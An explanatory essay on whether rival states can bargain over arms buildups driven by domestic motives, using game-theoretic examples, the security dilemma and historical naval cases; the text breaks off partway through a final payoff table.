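# Arms Buildups with Domestic Causes: Can Rivals Bargain over Them?

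## What a rival-driven buildup, a domestic motive and a bargain are

An arms buildup is a sustained increase in the number or quality of a state's weapons. Governments start buildups for different reasons, and the reason affects how a buildup might be stopped. Suppose that a navy grows by four battleships a year. Its government may fear a neighbour's fleet. Or the shipyards may need orders, voters in the port towns may like the wages, and the monarch may like ships. If the government is acting out of fear, the neighbour can offer to have fewer ships of its own. If the motives are domestic, it is much harder to see what the neighbour could offer, because a cut in its own fleet would not reduce the other country's shipyards' need for work.

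Can the neighbour pay or trade for a limit on the buildup in both situations, or only when fear drives it? Scholars of international relations have debated this mostly in relation to warships and missiles. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and governments are spending heavily on data centres, partly in response to foreign competitors and partly for domestic reasons.

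### Two motives for building

A rival-driven buildup is one that would shrink if a particular rival armed less. A domestic motive is a gain from building that arises inside the state, such as votes, jobs, budgets or national pride, and does not depend on what a rival builds. Both definitions depend on what would happen to a building programme if the rival had fewer ships and conditions at home stayed the same. If the programme would continue at the same pace, something other than the rival is sustaining it.

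A state that keeps building when its rival stops does not necessarily have a domestic motive. A revisionist state, one that wants more than it has and would arm even if it were safe, may keep building because a weaker rival is an easier target. A state may also keep building because it has another enemy on a different border.

Rival-driven and domestically driven buildups are ideal types, and most real buildups mix the two. A government that orders ten ships might have ordered four anyway to keep its shipyards open and added six because of its neighbour's fleet. The neighbour's restraint could then remove six ships at most. The motives can also be hard to separate. A minister who wants contracts for his district will talk in parliament about the enemy, because that argument is more persuasive. Voters who take pride in a big fleet may be proud that it is bigger than a rival's, and this pride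 fits the domestic type badly because it depends on what the rival builds. The German fleet that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built before 1914 is a much-disputed case of mixed motives.

Theories of arms control have mostly dealt with rival-driven buildups. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis traced this focus to realism, the school that starts from the absence of any authority above states. Realists treat states as the main actors and think the external environment influences states' conduct more than their domestic make-up does. Jervis thought realism had shaped even the arms control writers who rejected much of it. Theorists who start from realism will naturally look to other states for both the cause of a buildup and its remedy.

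Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, sorts buildups by a different test. He asks whether arming was the best way for the state, given its security environment, to get security and protect its other vital interests. A buildup can fail this test and still be rival-driven. A government may build out of real fear but choose badly, because the new ships frighten the neighbour into building more. The neighbour could still shrink that buildup by building less. The prospects for bargaining depend on how the builder would respond to an offer, not on whether the buildup was wise.

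### What counts as a bargain

A bargain here is an agreement, written or tacit, that each side prefers to continuing its buildup. Two governments that detest each other can strike a bargain if both benefit, but limits that one side forces on the other do not qualify. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* makes the same distinction. It defines arms control as limiting the quality, quantity or use of weapons by tacit or explicit agreement, and excludes from the usual meaning the disarmament that the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s.

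Bargains over arms take several forms. Two states can each scrap the same number of ships. They can fix a ratio, say three to two, which keeps the stronger side ahead and so suits rivals of unequal strength. They can agree on a freeze, under which each keeps what it has and adds nothing. A freeze is easy to write down, and it favours whichever state is ahead when it begins. They can trade across issues, with one government limiting its ships in return for a concession on a tariff, a loan or a colony. They can also hold back without signing anything, each for as long as it sees the other doing so.

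An exchange across issues differs from the other kinds of bargain because a party that limits its shipbuilding gets something other than matching restraint in return. What it gets is called compensation, or a side payment. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this kind of trade issue linkage and describes it as a way to change what the parties stand to gain by joining two dissimilar disputes into one. Tacit restraint requires each side to be able to tell whether the other is holding back, but Oye points out that governments often disagree about what would count as a breach, or cannot detect one.

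*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three strategies for slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. A unilateral cut can start a bargain if the rival responds with its own cut and both keep reciprocating, but it is not a bargain by itself because the rival has promised nothing in return.

A bargain is possible only if there is a bargaining range, a set of terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. The idea comes from the study of war. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, describes a newer view of war as a bargaining failure, because fighting costs both sides a great deal and there must therefore be some settlement that both would have preferred. It contrasts this with the older view that a war made sense if the victor's prize exceeded the victor's costs. Powell (2006) quotes the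 political scientist James Fearon, who called the bargaining range the "wedge" of settlements that states without a taste for risk prefer to the gamble of conflict.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose two governments with unequal navies are negotiating a ratio between their fleets. The weaker would rather keep building than accept a fleet less than half the size of its rival's, and the stronger would rather keep building than let the weaker fleet exceed 70 percent of its own. Every ratio between 50 and 70 percent is then in the range. If admirals and shipbuilders at home persuade the weaker government to insist on at least 80 percent, the range is empty, and even skilled negotiators cannot find a ratio that both governments will accept.

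An empty bargaining range is only one reason talks fail. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) call arming puzzling for the same reason that war is, since negotiation could in principle produce the same outcome without the expense. Yet they find that arms control has been exceedingly rare. They mostly blame the difficulty of monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but letting them see that much may expose the state to attack. Powell's work on war suggests that large, rapid shifts in power can also make bargaining break down, because the parties cannot commit themselves to a deal. In both accounts, there may be terms that the two sides would prefer to conflict, but it is hard to ensure that they keep to them. Domestic motives may pose a more basic problem. If one government would rather build than accept any limit, better inspection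 will not help, because there is no limit for the inspectors to check.

### A worked example

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. Each of two states chooses whether to build a new class of ship or hold back. Building costs 4. A state that outbuilds its rival gains an advantage worth 6, and a state that falls behind loses 6. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each still bears the cost of 4. In each cell of the table, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

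| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B holds back, State A gets 0 by holding back too and 2 by building (the advantage of 6 less the cost of 4). If B builds, A gets −6 by holding back and −4 by building. Building therefore leaves A better off by 2 whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and end at −4, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

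This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual building. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both inform than if both keep quiet. Oye ranks the outcomes of the general game from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating alone. In the example, the payoffs for these outcomes are 2, 0, −4 and −6.

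In the table, holding back lowers a state's payoff by 2, whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises by 6 if the rival holds back, whatever the state itself does (from −6 to 0 if it holds back, from −4 to 2 if it builds). Under a mutual limit, each government therefore gives up 2 and gains 6. The net gain of 4 equals the money each saves by not building ships. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) identifies one source of the harm that arming does to a rival. In its formal model, even arms meant only for deterrence harm the other side, because a state that pays for them gets less out of living with the status quo, which makes its rival less secure.

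Officials have reasoned in much this way without game theory. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints part of a 1903 British memorandum that W. G. Nicholson wrote for the Committee of Imperial Defence about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build, which is the top left cell in the table above, the one with the zeros. Building looks prudent when that possibility is left out.

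The example simplifies a great deal. It makes the two states mirror images, for one thing. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. On Grey's view, falling behind would have cost Britain far more than it cost Germany. (Jervis calls the British position half correct, since German trade and colonies lay at the mercy of the Royal Navy.)

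The example also treats the choice as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worthless because each side does better by breaking it. But military budgets are set every year, and Oye argues that decisions about them resemble a repeated game, in which a government has to weigh today's gain from cheating against the cooperation it may lose later. If a breach leads the rival to build in every year that follows, the government that cheats gains 2 in the year of the breach and then gets −4 a year instead of 0. If δ is the weight it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, the later losses add up to 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is worthwhile as long as that sum is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least one third. A government would have to be very short-sighted to fall below that, though Oye observes that leaders in their final term are likely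 to discount the future more heavily than leaders who face re-election. The calculation also assumes that the rival notices the breach at once. A government that can hide the ships for five years gains 2 in each of those years, so the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman describe applies here too.

### What Deadlock looks like

Now suppose that State A, for whatever reason, values mutual building at 1 instead of −4. Its payoffs from best to worst are now 2 for building alone, 1 for mutual building, 0 for mutual restraint and −6 for holding back alone. Even with perfect inspection and complete trust in B, A would reject mutual restraint because it prefers that both build. B's payoffs have not changed, so B would still be 4 better off with a limit, but A would not agree to one.

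Deadlock is a game in which at least one side prefers mutual building to mutual restraint. Oye thinks that where Deadlock exists, coordinating policy cannot make both sides better off and the word "cooperation" loses its meaning. He also cites a warning from Harrison Wagner, who studies these games too, that analysts apply the Prisoner's Dilemma too quickly. Analysts should check whether the parties to a conflict have a common interest before asking why they failed to act on it.

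The warning matters because the two games look alike from outside. In both, the states build, talks fail and each government blames the other. The games differ in the states' preferences, which nobody can observe directly and which governments have good reason to misstate. Downs and his co-authors use the games' names for the preferences of a single participant, so a state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences can race against one with Deadlock preferences, as in the altered example.

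Deadlock also depends on which terms are open for discussion. In the altered example, A loses 1 by moving from a race to a limit and B gains 4, so A will reject any deal limited to ships, and the bargaining range for such deals is empty. If a deal could also give A something worth more than 1 while reducing B's gain by less than 4, both would be better off.

### Where a domestic motive could do damage

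Domestic politics changes the payoffs, and can push towards either more weapons or fewer. Jervis observes that pressing needs at home raise the opportunity cost of arms, so a government has less to gain from exploiting its rival and more to lose from a race. But he also thinks cooperation becomes especially hard, even between states content with what they have, if pressure from a military-industrial complex (the armed services and the firms that supply them) leads a government to value weapons for their own sake.

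A domestic motive could spoil a bargain in two ways, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. The first is by making continued building more attractive. A government that gives up ships also gives up the contracts, wages and naval budgets that come with them. Oye remarks that arms suppliers and defence planners, who stand to lose these, tend to resist the cancellation of a weapon even when the cancellation responds to a rival's action. In the example, a government with this added motive would give up more than 2 by holding back.

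A domestic motive could also make the rival's restraint less valuable in a bargain. A government that is building to support its shipyards may not have been worried much about the neighbour's fleet, in which case an offer to shrink that fleet would give it little. The value of the rival's restraint, assumed to be 6, might be 3 or 1.

Either effect can occur without the other. A cabinet may fear its neighbour as much as ever and also value the contracts. The neighbour's restraint is still worth 6 to that cabinet, which may well accept the deal if the contracts are small enough. Another cabinet may gain only modest benefits at home but not fear the neighbour at all, so the neighbour could scrap half its fleet without offering that cabinet anything it wanted.

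## The security dilemma, its room for bargains and the charge of status-quo bias

In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another less safe, so both may arm although neither wants to attack. Theorists of the security dilemma think many governments build weapons only because they fear a neighbour. Such a government loses nothing at home when it stops building, and it highly values the neighbour's restraint, both of which favour a bargain.

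### How fear alone produces a buildup

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article. He argued that groups without a common authority must worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first groups more to worry about. In Herz's account, this cycle can start even if no group is aggressive.

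In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, no government stands above states to enforce their promises. A rival may be a status-quo state, content with its territory and position, but its leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to stay content. A prudent government therefore buys some protection. Unlike bars on a householder's windows, arms usually make the neighbours less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. A neighbour that sees this danger adds ships of its own. The first government then faces a larger fleet and has more reason to build than it had at the start.

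Misreading makes this worse. Leaders who know they are peaceful tend to assume that the rival knows it too, so they take the rival's protests as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis gives an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and suggested that any nation that felt targeted was betraying a guilty conscience. On that reasoning, a Soviet government that armed because the treaty frightened it would have looked just like one planning an attack. Leaders who think this way also believe that the only drawback of arms is the money spent on them, so when in doubt they buy more.

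All this can happen even if every government's first choice is mutual disarmament. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit should do the same, or he will eat nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the worked example is harder to solve, because each state there would gain 2 by building alone even if it trusted its rival completely.

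Still, the core of the case for bargains is that each side fears the other's arms, so each has something to offer that the other wants. Governments can make a bargain more likely by reducing the fear of being caught holding back alone, which in Jervis's account drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could be relaxed about disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs before trouble spread. A state can therefore benefit from making its rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a government whose missiles can survive a first blow has less reason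 to fire them in a panic. In exchange, the United States would have given up some of its power to coerce the Soviet Union.

### Attack, defence and four kinds of rivalry

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the weapons and policies used for attack differ visibly from those used for defence.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset a given sum that its rival has spent on forces for attack. If the rival spends 100 and offsetting this takes only 50, which the rival can then offset with 25, and so on, the additions shrink at every step and total spending rises by 200 before it settles. If offsetting 100 takes 120, the next step takes 144, and the race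 has no natural end. Two frightened states may therefore stop without a treaty where defence is cheap.

Whether it is better to strike first or wait also matters. When attack has the advantage, a crisis gives both sides a reason to move early, and governments have to react to ambiguous signs because the war may be over by the time the signs are clear. Beliefs about this matter as much as the facts. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded European leaders that the next war would also be short and that whoever moved first would win it. Jervis thinks this belief helps to explain why defence budgets before 1914 reacted so sharply to increases elsewhere. Trench warfare then proved the belief wrong. He writes that if the armies had known how strong defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches, which each could have done without giving the other any reason to strike.

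The other variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a contented state can choose to buy only defensive arms. Contented states can then recognise each other, and they have warning when another state starts to buy offensive arms. States could also agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack, as President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933.

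Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the wars spent a lot of time trying to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and often gave up. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons fell well to one side, even if no fine line could be drawn. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, since fixed guns and forts cannot occupy territory. Russia's railways, built to a wider gauge than its neighbours', made invasion harder in both directions. Most of the delegates agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But even forts can serve aggression. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in, the countries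 of Central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies very differently.

Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | A contented state has to arm as an aggressor would, and nobody can tell which it is | States still alarm one another, but each can offset the other's arms cheaply, so all can be fairly safe |
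| Offensive and defensive arms look different | A contented state can show its intentions and gets warning of an attack, but aggression can pay and defence may cost too much | Contented states are safe and can see that their neighbours are content |

Europe before 1914 belongs in the top left cell, at least as its leaders saw it. A rivalry in which both sides rely on submarine-launched nuclear missiles comes close to the bottom right cell. These missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how many it needs without counting its rival's. Jervis says that this breaks the link between the two arsenals on which the arms race depends. He also reports the objection that third parties may treat the number of missiles as a measure of power and resolve, so a government that is perfectly safe may still feel that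 it has to keep up.

### Why a limit can hold with nobody to enforce it

The limit in the worked example can hold without an enforcer as long as δ, the weight each government gives to next year's payoff, is at least 1/3. Each government threatens to answer a breach by building every year from then on. This threat is credible because a government that expects its rival to build does better by building too.

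The threshold depends on the military situation. If v is the value of outbuilding the rival and c is the cost of building (6 and 4 earlier), a state that breaches the limit gains v − c once and then loses c every year, so the limit holds if δ is at least 1 − c/v. A stronger advantage for attack raises v, because being ahead is worth more and being behind is more dangerous. The table keeps c at 4 and also shows the case where the rival takes five years to notice the breach, in which δ⁵ must be at least 1 − c/v.

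| Value of being ahead (v) | Gain from a year's breach | Lowest δ if the rival notices after a year | Lowest δ if the rival notices after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

A limit saves each side 4 in every row, and only the temptation to cheat changes. If being ahead were worth less than 4, neither state would want to build even if it were sure of a lead, and they would need no bargain. So mutual limits are most useful to fearful states in the conditions that make those limits hardest to keep, though in this example they remain possible throughout. Slow detection undermines limits more than a strong attacker does, which fits Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on monitoring.

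Governments can lower the threshold by dividing a large exchange into small ones, an idea Jervis takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two states cut their fleets in four stages, and cheating at one stage gains 0.5 instead of 2 but still ends the whole bargain, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/9. Milder punishment raises the threshold. If the rival responds by building for only one year and then returns to the limit, a state that cheats gains 2 and loses 4 only once, so δ has to be at least 1/2.

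This reasoning treats arming as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which, as Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races*, leaves out both the accumulation of arms from year to year and the decision to use them. Both omissions make the bargain look easier to sustain than it is. A government that cheats for one year still has the extra ships in the next. If a year's lead is enough to win a war, that government may never face the long run of bad years that was supposed to deter it. The threshold of one third therefore applies only to rivals who could not destroy each other with a head start. For other rivals, the limit has to leave each side enough arms to survive a breach.

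### Schweller's objection

The argument so far assumes that the two governments want only to be safe. Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, attacked this assumption in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). Neorealism, the version of realism that Kenneth Waltz developed, explains what states do by the absence of any authority above them and by how power is distributed among them. It assumes that states want at least to survive. Schweller argued that many of Waltz's followers had turned this minimum into a description of what all states want. He called this a status-quo bias because they wrote as if every state were a status-quo state.

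Schweller argued that if all states wanted only to keep what they had, and all knew this, they would have no reason to arm and anarchy would be harmless, just as nobody would buy locks in a world that had never known crime. Revisionist states are therefore needed to explain the fear from which the theory starts, but the theory leaves them out. If a revisionist state arms to take territory and its neighbour arms to stop it, the neighbour has understood the situation correctly, and neither state is caught in a tragic misunderstanding.

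This charge is serious for bargaining because, if buildups usually begin with a state that wants to change borders, an offer of mutual restraint does not address the cause. The aggressor may even welcome a limit to keep its victim weak. Jervis had conceded the danger nearly two decades earlier. Between the wars, British leaders who thought that needless fear had helped to cause the First World War were too ready to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Their policy would have suited a contented Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe".

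But Schweller's argument depends on the words "and all knew it". Contented states that cannot be sure of each other's aims may arm against a revisionist that does not exist. Aggression has to seem possible, and history gives states reason to think it is, even if the past aggressors were not the rival in question. Jervis's point about successors explains why this uncertainty is hard to remove. Even a state that knew its rival's present aims perfectly could not know what the rival's next government would want.

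Geography can also make states fear each other even when they know that all of them are content. Germany before 1914 lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both at once, so it planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. Jervis thinks even a Germany with no wish to expand would have been almost forced to adopt such a plan. France and Russia could not let Germany have the means to beat them one at a time, whatever its intentions. Schweller's objection has less force here because the fear came from what each side needed for its own defence, though a sceptic could reply that three contented states would have had little reason to expect a war.

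Schweller returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010), his reply to Harrison Wagner in a symposium on Wagner's book *War and the State* (2007). Wagner argued that realists' best-known arguments do not follow from their premises. He said that the absence of anything to prevent war under anarchy does not explain why states fail to settle. Both men doubt that anarchy and the wish to survive are enough to produce conflict, but they explain conflict differently. Schweller's 1996 article adds states with ambitions. Wagner looks for whatever stops the parties from agreeing, and his approach can also cover ambitious states, since even a conqueror may prefer a favourable settlement to a costly war.

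Wagner's approach is useful here because it separates whether a state is greedy from whether it would accept any bargain, two questions that the charge of status-quo bias conflates. In the worked example, a revisionist that values a lead at 12 instead of 6 still gains 4 a year from a mutual limit, provided that it cares enough about the future and cannot win outright by cheating. Revisionists leave less room for bargains, and some leave none, but their existence does not show that bargaining is impossible.

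### Showing one's motives, and reading them

Fearful states would bargain more easily if they could prove that they were not greedy. Saying so does not prove it, because a greedy state can say the same thing. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory, argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) and later in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can prove it by sending a costly signal, a step that a state content with its position can accept but a greedy one would not want to take.

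Suppose that a government scraps the landing craft it would need for an invasion. A contented government, which never meant to invade, gives up a little protection, worth 1. A greedy government, which did mean to invade, gives up its plan, worth 10. Suppose also that being trusted is worth 3 to the contented government, because the neighbour stops building, and 8 to the greedy one, because a trusting neighbour is easier to attack. Only the contented government will scrap the craft, so the neighbour can tell which kind it faces. If the plan were worth only 6, the greedy government would scrap the craft as well and look for another way to exploit the neighbour's trust. The contented government would then have to make a larger sacrifice to set itself apart. There is a limit to how much it will sacrifice, because the loss from a cut that leaves it open to attack may exceed the value of being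 trusted.

Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a treaty that removed more Soviet than American missiles, and in December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without asking for an equal cut in return. Kydd reads these steps as signals that a Soviet government bent on expansion would not have sent. His reading is plausible, but the Soviet economy was also in trouble, and cuts that a government makes because it is short of money reveal less about its aims.

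This is a reply to Schweller. If contented states can reveal themselves, they can escape the dilemma, often through the limits they are trying to agree on. But a long and bitter arms race between two contented states then becomes harder to explain, and greed again becomes the suspected cause. Kydd accepted much of this in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (1997), whose title refers to security seekers that are recognizable as such. He concluded that they seldom fight one another. His argument therefore strengthens the case that fearful states can strike bargains, but weakens the claim that fear explains most conflicts.

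Charles Glaser answers by including both kinds of state in the theory. In his terms, a security seeker wants only to be safe, while a greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and a state can be both greedy and insecure. Policies that work on one kind of state can backfire on the other. In *Fear Factor*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Glaser (2024) describes deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy adversary. If China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve plain and use economic and political means to weaken them. If they are insecure, each of those measures may frighten them into arming more. In that case, he advises policymakers to take the security dilemma into account before deciding how to respond.

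A government must still find out which kind of state it faces. Governments have usually looked for things that a contented state would have no reason to want. Jervis notes that a new railway or port alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because its purpose must then be military. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. The inference was right in that case, but Jervis warns that it often goes wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others and therefore how much protection a rival might honestly think it needs.

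Counting weapons can also mislead observers about which state is the aggressor. Fearon analysed a race between a greedy state and a security seeker and found that the security seeker can be expected to arm more, because it needs the weapons to deter an attack. The greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army that it cannot use against a well-prepared neighbour. In this model, an outsider who assumed that the better-armed state was the aggressor would usually be wrong.

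### A race without mistaken fears

The replies so far depend on what states know about each other's motives. In James Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, states can waste money on arms even when they know each other's motives.

Fearon's 2011 draft shows, in a simpler setting, why states can need arms even when both are fully informed. Two states decide each year whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms last for ever, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many as the defender, so a high m means that defence is strong. Both states place some value on conquest, and each knows how much the other values it. Fearon finds that if conquest is worth the cost of one more unit and both states are patient, they build at the same pace up to the first level at which neither could win by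 adding a unit while the other added none. That level is the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1).

If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each state builds one unit and stops. If it needs twice as many, each builds two. At one and a half times, each builds three, and at 1.1 times, eleven. If the ratio falls to 1, so that any lead wins, they never stop building. None of these races ends in war, although in a richer version of the model the states may fight at once if building up to a stable level would cost too much.

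Arms limits can be set too low. In this model, two states with no arms are in danger because the first to build a single unit can conquer the other. A treaty that fixed both arsenals at zero would tempt each state to break it, unlike a treaty that fixed them at the stable level. In a richer version of the model, where the chance of victory rises gradually with relative strength, Fearon finds that the stable level is higher if the states are greedier, if war is less damaging, if attack is favoured, or if each state is less able to detect a sudden buildup by the other. Better inspection therefore permits lower limits and makes any given limit easier to keep.

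In the 2018 model, two states again choose how much to arm and whether to attack in successive periods, but their arms also affect how they settle a set of disputed issues, which might be fishing rights, tariffs or influence over a third country. A stronger state gets more of what it wants on these issues without fighting, so each has a reason to arm even if war is unlikely. The two can cooperate by agreeing to compete less in arms, but only within what *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* calls a "war constraint", which requires that each side still prefer the existing peace to attacking. Fearon describes the constraint as endogenous, meaning that it results from the states' own choices and is not fixed from outside.

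A made-up example, simpler than Fearon's model, shows how this can feed on itself. Two states each have an income of 10 a year and spend 2 on arms, so peace is worth 8 a year to each. A war would be an even gamble. The winner would have 14 a year and no rival left to arm against, and the loser would have nothing. War is therefore worth 7 a year on average, ignoring the damage, and both states prefer peace. Now suppose one state must spend 2.8 to be sure of deterring the other. Peace is now worth only 7.2 to that state, so war is almost as attractive, although the state's ambitions have not changed. The other state can work this out, so it needs more arms to deter a neighbour that has less to lose, and paying for them makes peace worth less to it too. Once either state has to spend more than 3, it would rather fight.

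Economists call this kind of harm, which one party's choice imposes on another, an externality. Both sides would be better off if both spent less, so they have room to bargain without first convincing each other of their good intentions. They have to find a level of arms low enough to make peace worth keeping for both and high enough that neither could win by a sudden buildup.

Fearon's model answers one part of the charge of status-quo bias. Schweller had asked how states that knew each other to be content could fear each other, and the states in the model can do so without being mistaken about anything. But they are not wholly content. They have disputes that arms can help them win, and the war constraint matters only if an attack would offer them something. Schweller could fairly say that this brings back a mild form of revisionism. The model gives better support to the claim that such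 states can still gain from arms limits than to the claim that contented states would race.

### A builder that is neither fearful nor greedy

A government might order ships because its shipyards need the work. It wants no territory and has no dispute that the ships would help settle. Such a government is neither a greedy state in Glaser's sense, since it has nothing to gain from expansion, nor a security seeker that arms out of fear.

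Neither deterrence nor reassurance has much effect on a government that arms only for domestic reasons. Deterrence threatens it with defeat in a war it does not intend to start, and the threat may help the shipyards' supporters argue for more ships. Reassurance addresses a fear the government does not have. It would believe a costly signal of its neighbour's peaceful intentions, but the signal would change nothing because it never doubted those intentions.

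A state that arms for domestic reasons would look greedy if it kept building after its rival had cut back. A rival that reasoned as Chamberlain did about Germany would then wrongly conclude that the state had designs on others. The state could correct this impression by giving up the ships, but it wants the ships themselves. It might be able to keep its shipyards busy with ships that are plainly useless for attack, where such ships exist. Jervis found offensive and defensive ships particularly hard to tell apart, except for short-range vessels fit only for defending a coast.

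The neighbour's alarm is real whatever the builder's motive. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, who complained as First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy, that many small states were buying great warships. "It is sport to them," Churchill wrote. "It is death to us." In his view, these states did not need navies to survive, as Britain did, and bought the ships to play a part in world affairs, but the ships might one day join a coalition against Britain.

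Fearon's feedback also works differently in this case. Arms make peace less valuable to a state that would rather have spent the money on something else. A government that counts the wages and contracts as a gain loses less by building, and may lose nothing, so peace stays attractive to it and it has no new reason to attack. Peace becomes less valuable to its neighbour, which has to pay for ships it does not want. The fearful neighbour would still gain a great deal from a limit, but the builder would gain little from the neighbour's restraint.

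## The case that domestic motives leave nothing to trade

Some scholars argue that a state with strong enough domestic motives will reject any mutual limit. This is true of only some states, depending on how much their decision-makers gain from building arms and whether they also worry about a rival.

### Who gains at home

In the armed services, money and careers depend on weapons. Graham Allison and Frederic Morris, in a 1970s essay called *Armaments and Arms Control*, objected to explaining each American weapon as an answer to a Soviet one. They found much of the explanation inside the government, where each service promotes the weapons that suit its idea of its mission and defends its share of the budget. A treaty threatens that share. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, points out that the Pentagon's job is to provide security by supplying weapons and military options, while arms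 control takes some of them away, so few Pentagon offices gain from a treaty. None of this requires cynicism, since an officer who has flown bombers for twenty years will probably believe that the country needs them.

Weapons makers worry about orders running out, because the thousands of engineers and machinists at a missile plant will find other jobs if the production line closes. In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth noticed that when a big American aerospace line was finishing one contract, the government tended to give it another, often for a successor to the same weapon. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed, for example, went from building the Polaris submarine missile to building its replacement, Poseidon. Soviet arms cuts would not have given Lockheed's engineers other work.

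Some programmes go ahead although no single group is strong enough to push them through. Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), blames coalitions whose members trade favours. Suppose that shipbuilders, landowners and colonial merchants each pay a fifth of a country's taxes, and that each group wants a programme that costs 5 and brings it 4. None of the programmes is worth its cost. But if the three groups vote for one another's programmes, each pays 3 in taxes (a fifth of 15) and receives 4, while the other taxpayers pay 6 and receive nothing. Snyder argues that a trade like this lay behind the German fleet laws, in which industrialists got ships and landowners got grain tariffs. An outsider will find such a coalition hard to bargain with, because the landowners know that the shipbuilders will stop voting for the tariff if they lose their ships.

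Leaders can also win votes by building weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) recounts how Richard Nixon courted conservative voters in 1968 by promising to restore American strategic superiority, partly with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, did not want an expensive ABM race but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. Johnson's fear does not fit the definition of a domestic motive, because a Soviet promise to hold back too, which he sought, would have removed it. Leaders can also gain popularity by agreeing to limit arms. Miller notes that the 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union helped Nixon look like a peacemaker while critics attacked him over Vietnam.

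The domestic benefit, d, is what decision-makers gain from building arms. It can be large even when the country as a whole loses, as in the example of the three groups.

### How large a domestic benefit a limit can survive

In the worked example, each state gets 0 if both hold back and −4 if they race, so both prefer to hold back together. Suppose building also gives each government a domestic benefit of d a year, whether or not the other builds.

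| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6, 2 + d |
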